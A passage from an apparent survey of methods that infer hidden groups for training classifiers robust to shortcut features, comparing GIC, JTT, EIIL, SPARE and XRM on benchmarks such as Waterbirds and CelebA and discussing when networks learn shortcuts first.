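If nobody can name the shortcut, a second dataset may still reveal it, because the shortcut's link with the label usually differs between datasets. Han and Zou's method GIC (group inference via data comparison) uses this difference. It needs only *comparison data* in which the groups occur in different proportions, whereas ZIN needs additional variables chosen by people.

GIC trains a classifier on a network's features, with parameters $w$ and output $\hat y_s$, to predict the shortcut value. Since no shortcut labels exist, the objective rewards two properties that a shortcut should have:

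$$\min_w\; H(y, \hat y_s) \;-\; \gamma\, \text{KL}\Big(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat y_s)\,\Big\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y \mid \hat y_s)\Big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the class label and the output on the training data, which is small if the output predicts the label well. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is large if the same output goes with different labels in the two datasets. The weight $\gamma$ balances the two terms.

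The balanced Waterbirds validation set can serve as comparison data. A bird on water is a waterbird in 85% of the training images but only 22% of the validation images. For a bird on land, the figures are 1.6% and 22%. A classifier that recognised birds perfectly and one that recognised backgrounds perfectly, with well-calibrated probabilities, would have these values:

| The classifier recognises | Cross-entropy | Divergence | Objective |
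|---|---|---|---|
| the bird | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the background | 0.17 | 0.37 | $0.17 - 0.37\gamma$ |

At $\gamma = 0$, GIC would select the bird, which is useless for inferring groups. Once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.45, it selects the background. EIIL fixes a model and searches for environments in which its predictions violate invariance, whereas GIC fixes two datasets and searches for predictions that violate invariance between them.

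When the comparison data have no class labels, Han and Zou replace $y$ in the divergence with the network's features and argue that this gives a lower bound on the original term. The bound requires images of the same group to look alike in both datasets. If the comparison data came from another camera or hospital, the features could differ even if the link between shortcut and label were the same.

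The advantage of GIC's groups depends on the second stage. In its best version this is *selective mixup*, which blends pairs of examples that share a class but not a shortcut value, or the reverse. Han and Zou report these worst-group accuracies:

| Source of the groups | Waterbirds: group DRO / mixup | CelebA: group DRO / mixup |
|---|---|---|
| ERM predictions | 75.6% / 82.1% | 77.2% / 80.6% |
| EIIL | 77.2% / 85.7% | 81.7% / 84.9% |
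| GIC, labelled comparison data | 80.2% / 86.3% | 82.1% / 89.4% |
| True groups | 89.9% / 89.2% | 87.2% / 89.3% |

With group DRO, GIC is only 0.4 points better than EIIL on CelebA and almost ten points worse than using the true groups on Waterbirds. With mixup, it matches the result from the true groups on CelebA. Using the comparison data without class labels changed the mixup results by less than a point. But Han and Zou used worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set to decide when to stop training, so these results still depend on knowing the shortcut.

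GIC also depends on how different the two datasets are. If the groups have the same proportions in both, the divergence is zero even for the true shortcut, and the method amounts to inferring groups from ERM predictions. When no second dataset exists, Han and Zou propose building one by sampling a first-stage model's errors and the remaining training examples at different rates. This removes the need for outside information, but the comparison is then informative only if the model's errors already reveal the shortcut.

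## How well inferred groups match true groups, and how much that matters

An inferred group can miss members of the true group and include examples from other groups. Recall is the share of the true group that a method flags, and precision is the share of flagged examples that belong to the true group. Liu and colleagues also use *enrichment*, which is precision divided by the true group's share of the training data. An enrichment of 10 means that the group is ten times as common among the flagged examples as in the training data.

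These measures describe one group at a time. The *Rand index* compares two complete ways of dividing a dataset. It takes every pair of examples and counts how often both divisions agree on whether the two belong together. As *Robust Model-Based Clustering of Voting Records* (2018) explains, two random divisions have no fixed expected score on this index, which makes low values hard to interpret. The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) therefore corrects for chance. Let $a_i$ be the sizes of the true groups, $b_j$ the sizes of the inferred groups and $n_{ij}$ the number of examples that true group $i$ and inferred group $j$ share. In the form that *Drift to Remember* (2024) gives,

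$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2} - E}{\frac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_i \binom{a_i}{2} + \sum_j \binom{b_j}{2}\Big] - E}, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_i \binom{a_i}{2}\,\sum_j \binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

where $\binom{m}{2}$ is the number of pairs among $m$ examples. The index is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 on average for random assignment and negative for anything worse.

Suppose a class has 1,000 pictures, 50 of them from the minority group. The table compares four flagged sets. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 pictures assigned to the correct group.

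| Flagged pictures | Recall | Precision | Enrichment | Accuracy | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minority, 200 majority | 100% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 40 minority, 40 majority | 80% | 50% | 10 | 95% | 0.56 |
| 20 minority, 0 majority | 40% | 100% | 20 | 97% | 0.54 |
| none | 0% | – | – | 95% | 0 |

The largest set has the highest recall, the set of 20 has the highest precision and accuracy, and the set of 80 has the highest ARI by a narrow margin. Flagging nothing gives higher accuracy than flagging every minority picture along with 200 others. The uncorrected Rand index has the same defect, since it is 0.90 for flagging nothing and 0.68 for the largest set.

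*Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) clusters data with four known groups in two ways, by the examples' features and by their gradients from a logistic regression. Measured by the ARI, the gradient clusters matched the true groups noticeably better. In logistic regression, the gradient is the feature vector multiplied by the prediction error, so clustering gradients combines the information in the features with that in an error set.

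### What Just Train Twice flags

Liu and colleagues measured how well JTT's error set captures the group where ERM's test accuracy is lowest. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Benchmark | Recall | Precision | Group's share of training data | Enrichment | Error set's share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% | 15.9 | 5% |
| CelebA | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% | 10.4 | 9% |
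| MultiNLI | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 2.2 | about 30% |
| CivilComments | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 8.7 | 11% |

Recall of the worst group is high, but at least four fifths of every error set comes from other groups. On MultiNLI, the first-stage model misclassifies nearly a third of the training pairs, so a recall of two thirds is unimpressive. JTT also closes the least of the gap to group DRO on this dataset (48%). On the other three datasets, enrichment for the worst group does little to predict how much of the gap JTT closes, since JTT closes more of it on CivilComments than on Waterbirds.

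Enrichment tends to be higher in groups where ERM is less accurate. On MultiNLI, it falls from 2.2 for neutral pairs with a negation, where ERM's test accuracy is 67.9%, to 0.19 for contradictions with a negation, where accuracy is 94.5%. An error set therefore over-represents any group that is hard for the network to classify, whether or not a shortcut is the reason. For example, about three quarters of the CelebA error set consists of blond women, whose gender is evidence for the correct label.

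Waterbirds is small enough that JTT's error set can be reconstructed in full. JTT's recall of 87.5% on the 56 waterbirds on land means it found 49 of them, and its precision of 19.1% implies an error set of about 257 images. The approximate counts for the other groups come from their enrichment. The last column shows the mix of training examples after JTT repeats the error set 100 times.

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of training data | Share after repetition |
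|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% |

Repeating the error set only 50 times would raise waterbirds on land from about 1% to about 14% of the training sample. Repeating it 100 times adds two more points, and no number of repeats could raise the share above 19.1%, which is the error set's precision for this group.

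The reconstruction also shows how much the choice of target group affects the scores. JTT found 88% of the waterbirds on land but only about 37% of the landbirds on water. Over both minority groups, its recall is about 49% and its precision about 46%. Kumar's blur test has higher recall over both groups but lower precision, at 36.6%. That precision is above JTT's 19.1% only because the JTT figure counts waterbirds on land alone.

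### Why an imprecise error set can work

Liu and colleagues tested what makes the Waterbirds error set useful by replacing every image in it with a random image from the same true group. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. The set's usefulness seems to depend on how many images come from each group, and little on whether the first-stage model got those images wrong. The test is weaker for waterbirds on land than for the other groups, because the error set already has 49 of the 56 images in that group, and any 49 distinct images from it would include at least 42 of the same ones.

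The other change, removing the waterbirds on water, caused a six-point drop. These images are false positives if the aim is to find minority groups. By the reconstructed counts, removing them raises precision over the two minority groups from 46% to about 97% and leaves recall unchanged, so neither measure reflects the drop.

The link between background and label after repetition may explain this. The table shows the share of waterbirds among pictures with each background, assuming the factor stays at 100.

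| Training sample | Waterbirds among pictures on water | Waterbirds among pictures on land |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 85% | 2% |
| Full error set repeated | 68% | 56% |
| Waterbirds on water removed from the error set | 13% | 56% |

With the full error set, the background barely predicts the type of bird, because the extra copies of waterbirds on water offset the extra copies of landbirds on water. Without the false alarms, the correlation reverses, and a model could lower its loss by learning the reversed rule.

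Reweighting with an error set works if the resulting mix of groups makes the shortcut uninformative, and even an imprecise set can produce such a mix by luck or through tuning. The reweighting factor is chosen by worst-group validation accuracy, so tuning tends to select a setting in which the set's false positives happen to balance the groups.

### Missed examples and false alarms

Han and Zou argue that earlier work focused on the second stage and neglected the accuracy of the groups, which they say explains much of the gap between inferred and true groups. Kumar instead argues that recall matters more than precision because false alarms do little harm.

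For reweighting, a short calculation shows what each kind of mistake does. Let $p$ be the minority group's share of its class, $r$ its recall, $f$ the share of the majority group that is wrongly flagged and $\lambda$ the number of times each flagged example appears. The minority group's share of the class becomes

$$\frac{p\,\big(1 + (\lambda - 1)\,r\big)}{p\,\big(1 + (\lambda - 1)\,r\big) + (1-p)\,\big(1 + (\lambda - 1)\,f\big)}$$

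As $\lambda$ grows, the minority group's share of the class approaches the precision within the class, so a larger $\lambda$ can make up for missed minority examples but not for majority examples included by mistake. In the example with 1,000 pictures, upweighting the set that contains all 50 minority pictures and 200 others can never raise the minority share above 20%, while upweighting the set with 20 minority pictures and no others raises it to exactly half at $\lambda = 46$.

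Low recall reduces the variety of minority examples that the second stage trains on. At $\lambda = 46$, 97% of the minority group's weight is on 20 pictures, which a large network can memorize. How much this hurts depends on the second stage. AFR did well on Waterbirds with only about 11 held-out waterbirds on land, but it retrained only one layer.

Experiments support each side. The best evidence for recall is Liu and colleagues' comparison of JTT with CVaR DRO on CelebA. CVaR DRO's selection had slightly higher precision for blond men than JTT's error set but far lower recall (13% against nearly 95%), and its final model did much worse on the worst group. But CVaR DRO also differs from JTT in that it keeps changing its selection and gives the remaining examples no weight.

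The cleanest evidence that low precision does harm comes from the Colored MNIST experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the first-stage predictions at random. Because mismatched digits are so rare in that dataset, replacing 1% of the predictions lowers precision from 100% to roughly a third, while recall stays at about 99%. JTT lost eight points of worst-group accuracy as a result. With 10% replaced, precision is about 5% and recall is still above 97%, and the loss grew to 25 points.

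In Kumar's experiment, sampling the four groups from the blur test equally lowers the share of training images with matching backgrounds from 95% to about 78%, whereas sampling the true groups equally lowers it to 50%. The false alarms account for most of this difference, and they may be part of the reason worst-group accuracy was five points lower than with the true groups.

Precision should matter more for group DRO, because it uses only the average loss of each inferred group. If the waterbirds in JTT's error set formed a group, 49 of its 185 members would be on land. If the group's average loss were 0.5 and the model fitted the other images perfectly, the average loss on those 49 would be about 1.9. The seven missed waterbirds on land would make up less than 1% of their inferred group and have almost no influence. But an error set misses only images that the first-stage model classified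 correctly, and these presumably need the least help.

Sohoni and colleagues' clustering experiments on CelebA are consistent with this analysis. Switching to BiT features greatly raised precision for blond men but lowered recall by 20 points. Worst-group accuracy with group DRO still rose by about 34 points, so Kumar's claim that recall matters more than precision does not hold in this case.

### What GIC's accuracy shows

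Han and Zou compared the minority groups that GIC infers with those inferred from ERM predictions and by EIIL. GIC had higher precision on almost all of their datasets. Its recall was above 60% on every dataset and above 80% on Colored MNIST, CelebA and CivilComments. In second-stage training with group DRO and mixup, GIC's groups also gave higher worst-group accuracy than the other inferred groups. The same was true with two simpler methods: subsampling, which discards examples until all inferred groups are equally large, and upsampling, which repeats examples from the inferred minority groups.

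| Source of the groups | Waterbirds: subsampling / upsampling | CelebA: subsampling / upsampling |
|---|---|---|
| ERM predictions | 79.4% / 83.8% | 78.5% / 81.5% |
| EIIL | 81.9% / 81.3% | 82.8% / 84.8% |
| GIC, labelled comparison data | 83.5% / 84.1% | 86.1% / 87.2% |

GIC's gain over ERM predictions is large on CelebA but only 0.3 points with upsampling on Waterbirds. Upsampling seems to work on Waterbirds even when the inferred groups are inaccurate, which is consistent with JTT's error set. These comparisons can't show whether precision or recall matters more, because GIC usually improves both.

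Another experiment comes closer to testing group accuracy in general, because it uses the same method, GIC, throughout. Han and Zou varied the amount of comparison data on Colored MNIST. With 10 to 1,000 labelled examples, GIC was much worse at recognising the colour than with 3,000 to 10,000 unlabelled ones, and the final model's worst-group accuracy was also lower.

However, better groups do not always improve results more than better tuning does. Han and Zou also ran their second stages without using worst-group validation accuracy to decide when to stop. On Waterbirds, this lowered GIC's results by 3.1 to 6.4 points, depending on the second stage, whereas replacing ERM's groups with GIC's had raised results by 0.3 to 4.6 points. The groups mattered more on CelebA, where GIC's groups raised results by 4.9 to 8.8 points and stopping without group labels lowered them by 2.0 to 5.4.

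GIC's mistakes also follow a pattern that Han and Zou call *semantic consistency*. On CelebA, 91.7% of the misclassified people were women classified as men, typically because their hair was short or covered by a hat. The rest were men, mostly with long hair, classified as women. On Waterbirds, 71.3% of the mistakes were water backgrounds classified as land, often because of branches or green plants, and the rest were land backgrounds with large blue areas.

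The same mistake can have opposite effects in different second stages. If a short-haired blond woman is wrongly placed in the inferred group of blond men, subsampling or upsampling gives extra weight to blond women, who were already a large group. Mixup blends images of blond women with images from that inferred group to break the link between blond hair and a typically female appearance. For that, a short-haired woman may be more useful than a long-haired man. Han and Zou suggest that this is why mixup does about as well with GIC's groups as with the true ones on CelebA, though they support the explanation with example images rather than a controlled test. The explanation also points to a weakness of precision and recall, which count an image as wrong even if the network treats it like a true member of the inferred group.

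### How much true groups add

A fair measure of how much true groups help has to keep the second stage the same. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) makes this possible with a benchmark of eight methods and more than 5,000 trained models. In the benchmark, EIIL and the oracle both use group DRO. SPARE samples its clusters by size, and *group balancing* draws equally from the true groups.

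Their benchmark includes two new datasets with four classes each. In SpuCoAnimals, the classes are landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs, and the shortcuts are backgrounds. In SpuCoSun, the classes are kinds of scene, such as residential and recreational, and the shortcut is an inserted object, such as a pumpkin or a tennis ball. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset | Group DRO: EIIL's groups / true groups | Sampling: SPARE's groups / true groups |
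|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.5% / 85.7% | 91.6% / 88.1% |
| CelebA | 78.9% / 89.4% | 86.5% / 88.6% |
| UrbanCars | 78.9% / 78.9% | 80.5% / 82.7% |
| SpuCoAnimals | 64.9% / 67.1% | 61.6% / 69.9% |
| SpuCoSun | 65.9% / 65.5% | 62.2% / 69.9% |

With group DRO, true groups add at most about two points over inferred groups, except on CelebA, where they add more than ten. With sampling, they add around eight points on the two new datasets, but SPARE does better than true groups on Waterbirds, perhaps because it can give small clusters more than an equal share. Results for the same method vary by up to four points between training runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. True groups are evidently not a strict upper limit, and their value depends on the dataset and the second stage.

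All of these methods had validation sets with group labels, and most of those sets were balanced. Delzer and Bender tested harsher conditions, with little data and very few minority examples in training or validation. They ran each correction method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which, like ExMap, clusters heatmaps of what influenced each prediction. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or the imbalance was severe, and Delzer and Bender conclude that the need for group labels limits the practical use of many methods. A small gap between inferred and true groups on the standard benchmarks may therefore widen when minority examples are scarce.

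### Scoring the groups directly

If accurate groups lead to accurate final models, one could choose the first-stage settings by checking only the accuracy of the groups. The usual procedure is to infer groups with each combination of settings, train a final model on them and measure its worst-group validation accuracy. Joshi and colleagues estimate that choosing settings this way takes about 100 times as much computation for group-inference methods as for other methods. They propose running only the inference step on a validation set with group labels and counting how often it correctly assigns an example to the majority or the minority.

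The procedure differs slightly between methods:

- For JTT, the misclassified validation examples count as the inferred minority.
- For EIIL, the two inferred environments have no names, so Joshi and colleagues try both ways of labelling them and keep the more accurate one.
- For SPARE, they try each cluster of a class as the majority, merge the others into the minority and again keep the most accurate version.

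On UrbanCars, SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun, this score correlated strongly with the final model's worst-group test accuracy, though somewhat less so for SPARE. The correlation is across different settings of one method, so it does not show that a method with better groups will outperform one that uses its groups differently.

The right score depends on the validation set. Accuracy worked better than precision on UrbanCars and SpuCoSun, where the validation groups are balanced. The SpuCoAnimals validation set has 20 majority examples for every minority one, as in training, so assigning everything to the majority would be 95% accurate without identifying any minority examples. For such a set, Joshi and colleagues' results support using the lowest precision in any class as the score.

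A first-stage model can score well on validation images even if it fails to infer groups on the training data. If it has memorized the training data, JTT's error set is empty, but the model may still get a high score by misclassifying most minority images in the validation set. Joshi and colleagues avoided this on SpuCoAnimals by trying only one or two epochs for the first stage. A search over longer training would also have to check the groups inferred on the training data.

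The lower-compute procedure also still requires training final models to choose the second stage's settings, and someone must still know the shortcut and label the validation set. XRM's count of changed labels does not require this knowledge or labeling, but it measures how far the twins have reinforced each other's predictions, which may not match the groups a person would define.

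## The assumption that shortcuts are learned first

Whether inferred groups match the true ones depends largely on what the first-stage model learns first. Methods that infer groups from errors, early outputs or deliberately biased models all assume that the model predicts mainly from the shortcut at some point in its training. If $h_t$ is the model after $t$ updates, there must be some $t$ at which

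$$\Pr\big(h_t(x) \neq y \mid \text{minority}\big) \approx 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr\big(h_t(x) \neq y \mid \text{majority}\big) \approx 0$$

JTT has to stop near that point, while Learning from Failure and XRM try to make the condition last. Papers usually justify the assumption by calling shortcuts "easy", which can mean any of three things:

- The shortcut is simpler than the core feature.
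- The shortcut predicts the label better than the core feature does in the training data.
- The network learns the shortcut earlier.

Group inference only requires the network to learn the shortcut before the core feature. This is a separate claim from the shortcut being simpler or being more predictive, and none of the three implies another. A faint tint that matches the label in 50.1% of bird pictures is simpler than the bird, but using it barely reduces the training loss, so a network should learn the bird first. Now suppose that colour is the core feature of a digit dataset and matches the label 75% of the time, while shape is the shortcut and matches it 85% of the time. The shortcut is more predictive, but a network will probably learn it later because it is more complex. Finally, suppose that a small coloured dot always matches the label and a wide coloured border matches it 80% of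 the time. The two are equally simple and the dot is more predictive, but a network may learn the border first because it covers far more pixels.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) uses *availability* to mean how strongly a feature tends to influence a network, apart from how well it predicts the label. Its theory for networks with one hidden layer implies that a network can rely more on a highly available feature than on a more predictive one.

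The standard benchmarks also differ in whether the shortcut predicts the label better than the intended feature does. In Waterbirds, the background matches the label in 95% of the training images, but the bird matches it in practically all of them, so the shortcut is less predictive. In the two-class Colored MNIST, the shortcut is color, which is more predictive than shape, at 85% against 75%.

### Simplicity bias

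The main argument for the assumption is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple solutions. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) call a feature simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. In one of their synthetic datasets, each coordinate predicts the label perfectly by itself. A single threshold separates the classes on the first coordinate. On every other coordinate, the classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

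To see which coordinates a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled some of them among the examples, which breaks their link with the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple coordinate, but barely changed when they shuffled all the others. They got the same result with images that stack a handwritten 0 or 1 on a photograph of a car or truck, where networks used only the digit. Networks still preferred the simple coordinate when noise limited its best possible accuracy to 95%, even though each of the others allowed 100%.

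Most of these datasets have no minority group, because the simple feature is never wrong. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) links the extreme form of the bias, in which a network effectively forgets the other features, to training sets that the simple features suffice to classify completely. By contrast, Kirichenko and colleagues used stacked images to show that a network still learns the core feature when the shortcut is wrong in 1% or 5% of cases. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the early demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature.

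*Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that a network of fixed size relied more on the shortcut as the core task became harder, and that larger networks relied on it less. When the core task was easy, the network did not use the shortcut, even if the shortcut was strongly correlated with the core feature.

### When early outputs separate the groups

Yang and colleagues base SPARE, which clusters a network's outputs after an epoch or two, on a theorem about the start of training. They assume that each input is the sum of a core vector $v_c$, a shortcut vector $v_s$ and random noise, with all the feature vectors at right angles to each other. The network has two layers, and both its width and the number of training examples must be somewhat larger than the number of input dimensions. During an initial phase, such a network behaves almost like a linear model. The two features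 then contribute to its output in proportion to

$$\underbrace{\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}}_{\text{core feature}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n}}_{\text{shortcut}}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of examples in class $c$, $n_{c,s}$ is the number of those with shortcut value $s$, and $n_{c',s}$ is the number of examples in the other class with the same shortcut value. Both contributions grow linearly with the number of updates. In the example with the dot and the border, suppose the classes are equally large and the border's vector is twice as long as the dot's. The dot then contributes 0.5 and the border contributes $4 \times (0.4 - 0.1) = 1.2$, so the network learns the border more than twice as fast.

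Applying the formula to the Waterbirds counts shows what separation requires. The table omits noise and terms that are constant within each class. Positive outputs mean "waterbird", and the core vectors have length 1.

| Group | Output, shortcut vector of length 1 | Output, shortcut vector of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | −1.49 | −0.95 |
| Landbirds on water | −0.59 | −0.72 |
| Waterbirds on land | −0.49 | +0.05 |
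| Waterbirds on water | +0.41 | +0.28 |

With equally long vectors, the model misclassifies waterbirds on land but not landbirds on water, because landbirds are so common that the class itself contributes a lot. JTT's real error set has a similar imbalance. Yet within each class the two groups' outputs are 0.90 apart, so clustering can separate all four groups. With the shorter shortcut vector, the model makes no errors, but the outputs within each class still differ by 0.22. So the shortcut must outweigh the core feature to produce an error set, but it only has to have a visible effect on the outputs for clustering within classes.

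Yang and colleagues show that nearly all examples are separable in this way if the majority groups are much larger than the minority groups and the noise is small enough. They describe a second phase too, which ends when the nearly linear model has converged. It requires balanced classes and a *noise-to-signal ratio*, the spread of a feature divided by its length, that is much lower for the shortcut ($R_s$) than for the core feature ($R_c$). For a majority example, the core feature then contributes at most about

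$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,R_s}{R_c}$$

to an output that should be 1 or −1. If the shortcut's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the bound is 0.14 and the shortcut dominates. If the two ratios are equal, the bound is 1.41, which rules out nothing. The theorem also requires the minority's share of the data to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, which a constant share of 5% does not do. It explains why a strong, clean shortcut can dominate early, but it gives no way to check whether an unknown shortcut is strong or clean.

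Creager and colleagues offer more practical support for the assumption. EIIL worked better on Waterbirds with a partly trained first-stage model, and they suspect that ERM learns easily computed features, such as background colour, early in training. But memorization would also explain this result. Their ERM model eventually reached 100% training accuracy, so its mistakes would have disappeared whichever feature it had learned first.

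### Changing the label noise in Colored MNIST

Creager and colleagues also tested what happens when the shortcut is not the more predictive feature. In Colored MNIST, they varied the share of labels flipped at random before the digits are coloured. At every noise level, colour is equally simple and matches the recorded label in 85% of the training images. Shape matches the recorded label only in images whose labels were not flipped, so the two features are equally predictive when 15% of labels are flipped.

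| Label noise | Shape matches the label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.2 | less than 80% | EIIL equals or beats IRM with the supplied environments |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 80% to 90% | EIIL does worse than IRM but better than ERM |
| below 0.1 | more than 90% | ERM does well and EIIL fails |

ERM learns colour when the noise is high and shape when it is low. When Creager and colleagues replaced the first-stage model with a hand-coded one that uses only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level. EIIL therefore failed at low noise because its first-stage model had learned shape, the core feature, rather than because of its second stage.

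The inferred groups can also steer training towards the shortcut. Suppose 5% of the labels are flipped and the first-stage model classifies perfectly by shape. Its mistakes are then exactly the digits with flipped labels, so EIIL puts them in one environment and all other digits in the other. Shape predicts opposite labels in the two environments. Colour matches the recorded label 85% of the time in both, because the dataset assigns colours after flipping the labels. An invariant learner would therefore reject shape and keep colour, which matches only 10% of the labels in the test set.

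The experiment shows that a simple shortcut isn't enough for EIIL to work if the core feature predicts much better than the shortcut does. It doesn't show which feature the network learned first at low noise, so a first-stage model stopped earlier might still have relied on colour.

### XRM when the core feature is the simple one

Pezeshki and colleagues varied which feature is the core one and which is more predictive. They used four versions of Colored MNIST, and trained models on each with ERM and with group DRO using the groups inferred by XRM. In every version, the shortcut matches the label for only 10% of test examples. The last column gives the accuracy of a model that uses only the core feature.

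| Core feature | Matches in training: shape / colour | ERM | XRM | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% / 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape | 85% / 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 85% / 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| Colour | 75% / 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |

XRM comes within four points of the best possible result whenever shape is the core feature, even when shape is also the more predictive feature, a condition in which EIIL performs poorly. XRM's label changes seem to keep the twins relying on the feature they learn fastest, so it matters less whether the other feature predicts better. ERM's 67% in the second version is also evidence of simplicity bias, since a network that used only the more predictive feature would have scored 85%.

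When colour is the core feature, XRM does 28 to 35 points worse than ERM. XRM's twin networks treat colour as the shortcut, and group DRO then discourages the final model from using the one feature that still works at test time. Pezeshki and colleagues therefore recommend XRM for problems in which the model should ignore whatever it learns fastest. Someone has to make that judgement before using the method, because some of these versions cannot be distinguished using their pooled training data.

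The size of the losses is less certain. The second and third versions have the same mix of shapes, colours and labels in training, so ERM should learn the same classifier on both. A score of 67% on the second means the model follows shape in about three quarters of the images where shape and colour disagree. That model would score about 26% on the third version, but ERM scored 75%. By the same reasoning, a model that scored 71% on the first version would score about 15% on the fourth, far below XRM's 57%. Something besides the training distribution must have differed between these runs, possibly the choice of settings, and XRM's losses could have been larger without that difference.

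### How complexity and correlation set the order

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024; not the Qiu behind AFR) control complexity and correlation separately. Each input is a list of 1s and −1s. One set of positions determines the core feature, another determines the shortcut, and the two features agree in a share $\lambda$ of the training examples. They measure a feature's complexity by how long a network takes to learn it, so "simpler" and "learned earlier" mean almost the same when a feature is learned alone. The interesting case is a simple shortcut that competes with a perfectly predictive core feature.

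In the version that they analyse mathematically, each feature is a *parity*, the product of all the values in its positions. Let the core feature have $c$ positions, the shortcut $s$, and the whole input $n$. Their formulas for the gradient at the start of training imply that, up to constant factors,

$$\frac{\text{learning signal for the shortcut}}{\text{learning signal for the core feature}} \approx (2\lambda - 1)\; n^{(c-s)/2}$$

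If both features have the same number of positions and $\lambda = 0.9$, the ratio is 0.8 and the core feature has a slight advantage. If the shortcut has two fewer positions than the core feature and the input has 100 positions, the ratio is about 80, which favors the shortcut. Correlation can decide which feature is learned first when the two are similarly complex, but a modest difference in complexity can outweigh it.

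Once the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible, the gradient for the core feature is $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times what it would be without a spurious link. This factor is 0.36 at $\lambda = 0.9$, 0.19 at 0.95 and 0.04 at 0.99. The shortcut already predicts most examples correctly, so those examples contribute little to learning anything else. In the experiments, the delay became large only once $\lambda$ exceeded about 0.8, and even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature slowed learning.

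With parities, the network relies on the shortcut first and learns the core feature only much later, which is the order that group inference needs. *Staircase* functions are sums of products of increasing length, such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, and a network learns them one term at a time. With staircases for both features, the network instead learned parts of the shortcut and the core feature at the same time. Qiu, Kuang and Goel argue that this gradual learning resembles training on real data more closely.

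They ran the first stages of JTT and SPARE at every epoch on two such harder datasets. One used staircases of degree 10 for the shortcut and 14 for the core feature. The other stacked photographs of cats or dogs (the core feature) with photographs of trucks or cars (the shortcut). The overlap between the inferred and true minority groups, measured as the number of examples in both divided by the number in either, never reached 0.5.

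Low overlap alone does not prove failure, since JTT works on Waterbirds even though, by the reconstructed counts, its error set has an overlap of only about 0.31 with the two minority groups. The second-stage results are stronger evidence. Even with the best inferred groups from any epoch, upsampling did not improve worst-group accuracy, which was 42% on the staircases and 53% on the photographs. Guessing between two classes would give about 50%.

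On Waterbirds, Colored MNIST and the easy parity data, both methods could find the minority group. Qiu, Kuang and Goel conclude that these benchmarks are biased towards shortcuts that are much simpler than the core feature. Success on them is therefore weak evidence that error-based inference would find a complicated shortcut, which may have no suitable stopping point.

### Pretrained networks

Most results on Waterbirds and CelebA come from networks pretrained on ImageNet. Such a network may represent birds well before training on Waterbirds, which removes much of the reason to expect it to learn backgrounds first. Qiu, Kuang and Goel found that pretrained networks relied little on the shortcut throughout training on their stacked images, whether the shortcut was simple or complex. These networks also resisted strong correlations better than networks trained from scratch. On Waterbirds,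 a network trained from scratch never learned to recognise the birds.

Yang and colleagues report that groups separate sooner in pretrained networks. SPARE clusters outputs after one or two epochs on the standard benchmarks, whereas on Restricted ImageNet, where they trained from scratch, they show clear clusters at epoch eight. The two findings are compatible because a pretrained network can start with good features for both the bird and the background, so the background affects its outputs immediately without ever dominating them. According to the Waterbirds calculation, that would be enough for clustering within classes but not for a complete error set.

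The evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not support a general rule that pretrained networks learn shortcuts first:

- In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues (2025), CLIP classified more than half of the waterbirds on land correctly before any training on Waterbirds.
- *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) compares two differently constructed shortcut labels for Waterbirds. The model learned one of them faster than the true label in the early phase and the other more slowly. The large number of landbirds itself acted as another shortcut.
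- The blur test by Kumar (2026) picked up group membership in a pretrained network after it had converged.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* provides the most direct test of learning order, but its result depends on how the shortcut label is built, even within one dataset. In the same paper, a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label rose, which agrees with the theorem behind SPARE.

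When the encoder is frozen, only the classifier on top is still learning, so the order in which it learns features depends on how strongly the encoder already represents each one. In the encoder that Mertia and colleagues measured on UrbanCars, changing the background affected the similarity of two images about as much as changing the type of car, so the background had no initial advantage.

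## Whether unlabelled data can reveal which feature is spurious

Methods that infer groups from a model's mistakes rely on assumptions about what the model learns. An algorithm without such assumptions would have to identify the shortcut feature from the training data alone, which consist of inputs and class labels with no record of groups or environments.

Whether this is possible is a question of *identifiability*. A property of the process behind some data is identifiable if any two processes under consideration that differ in this property also produce different data. If $P_\theta$ is the distribution of the data under process $\theta$, and $\psi(\theta)$ is the property, then

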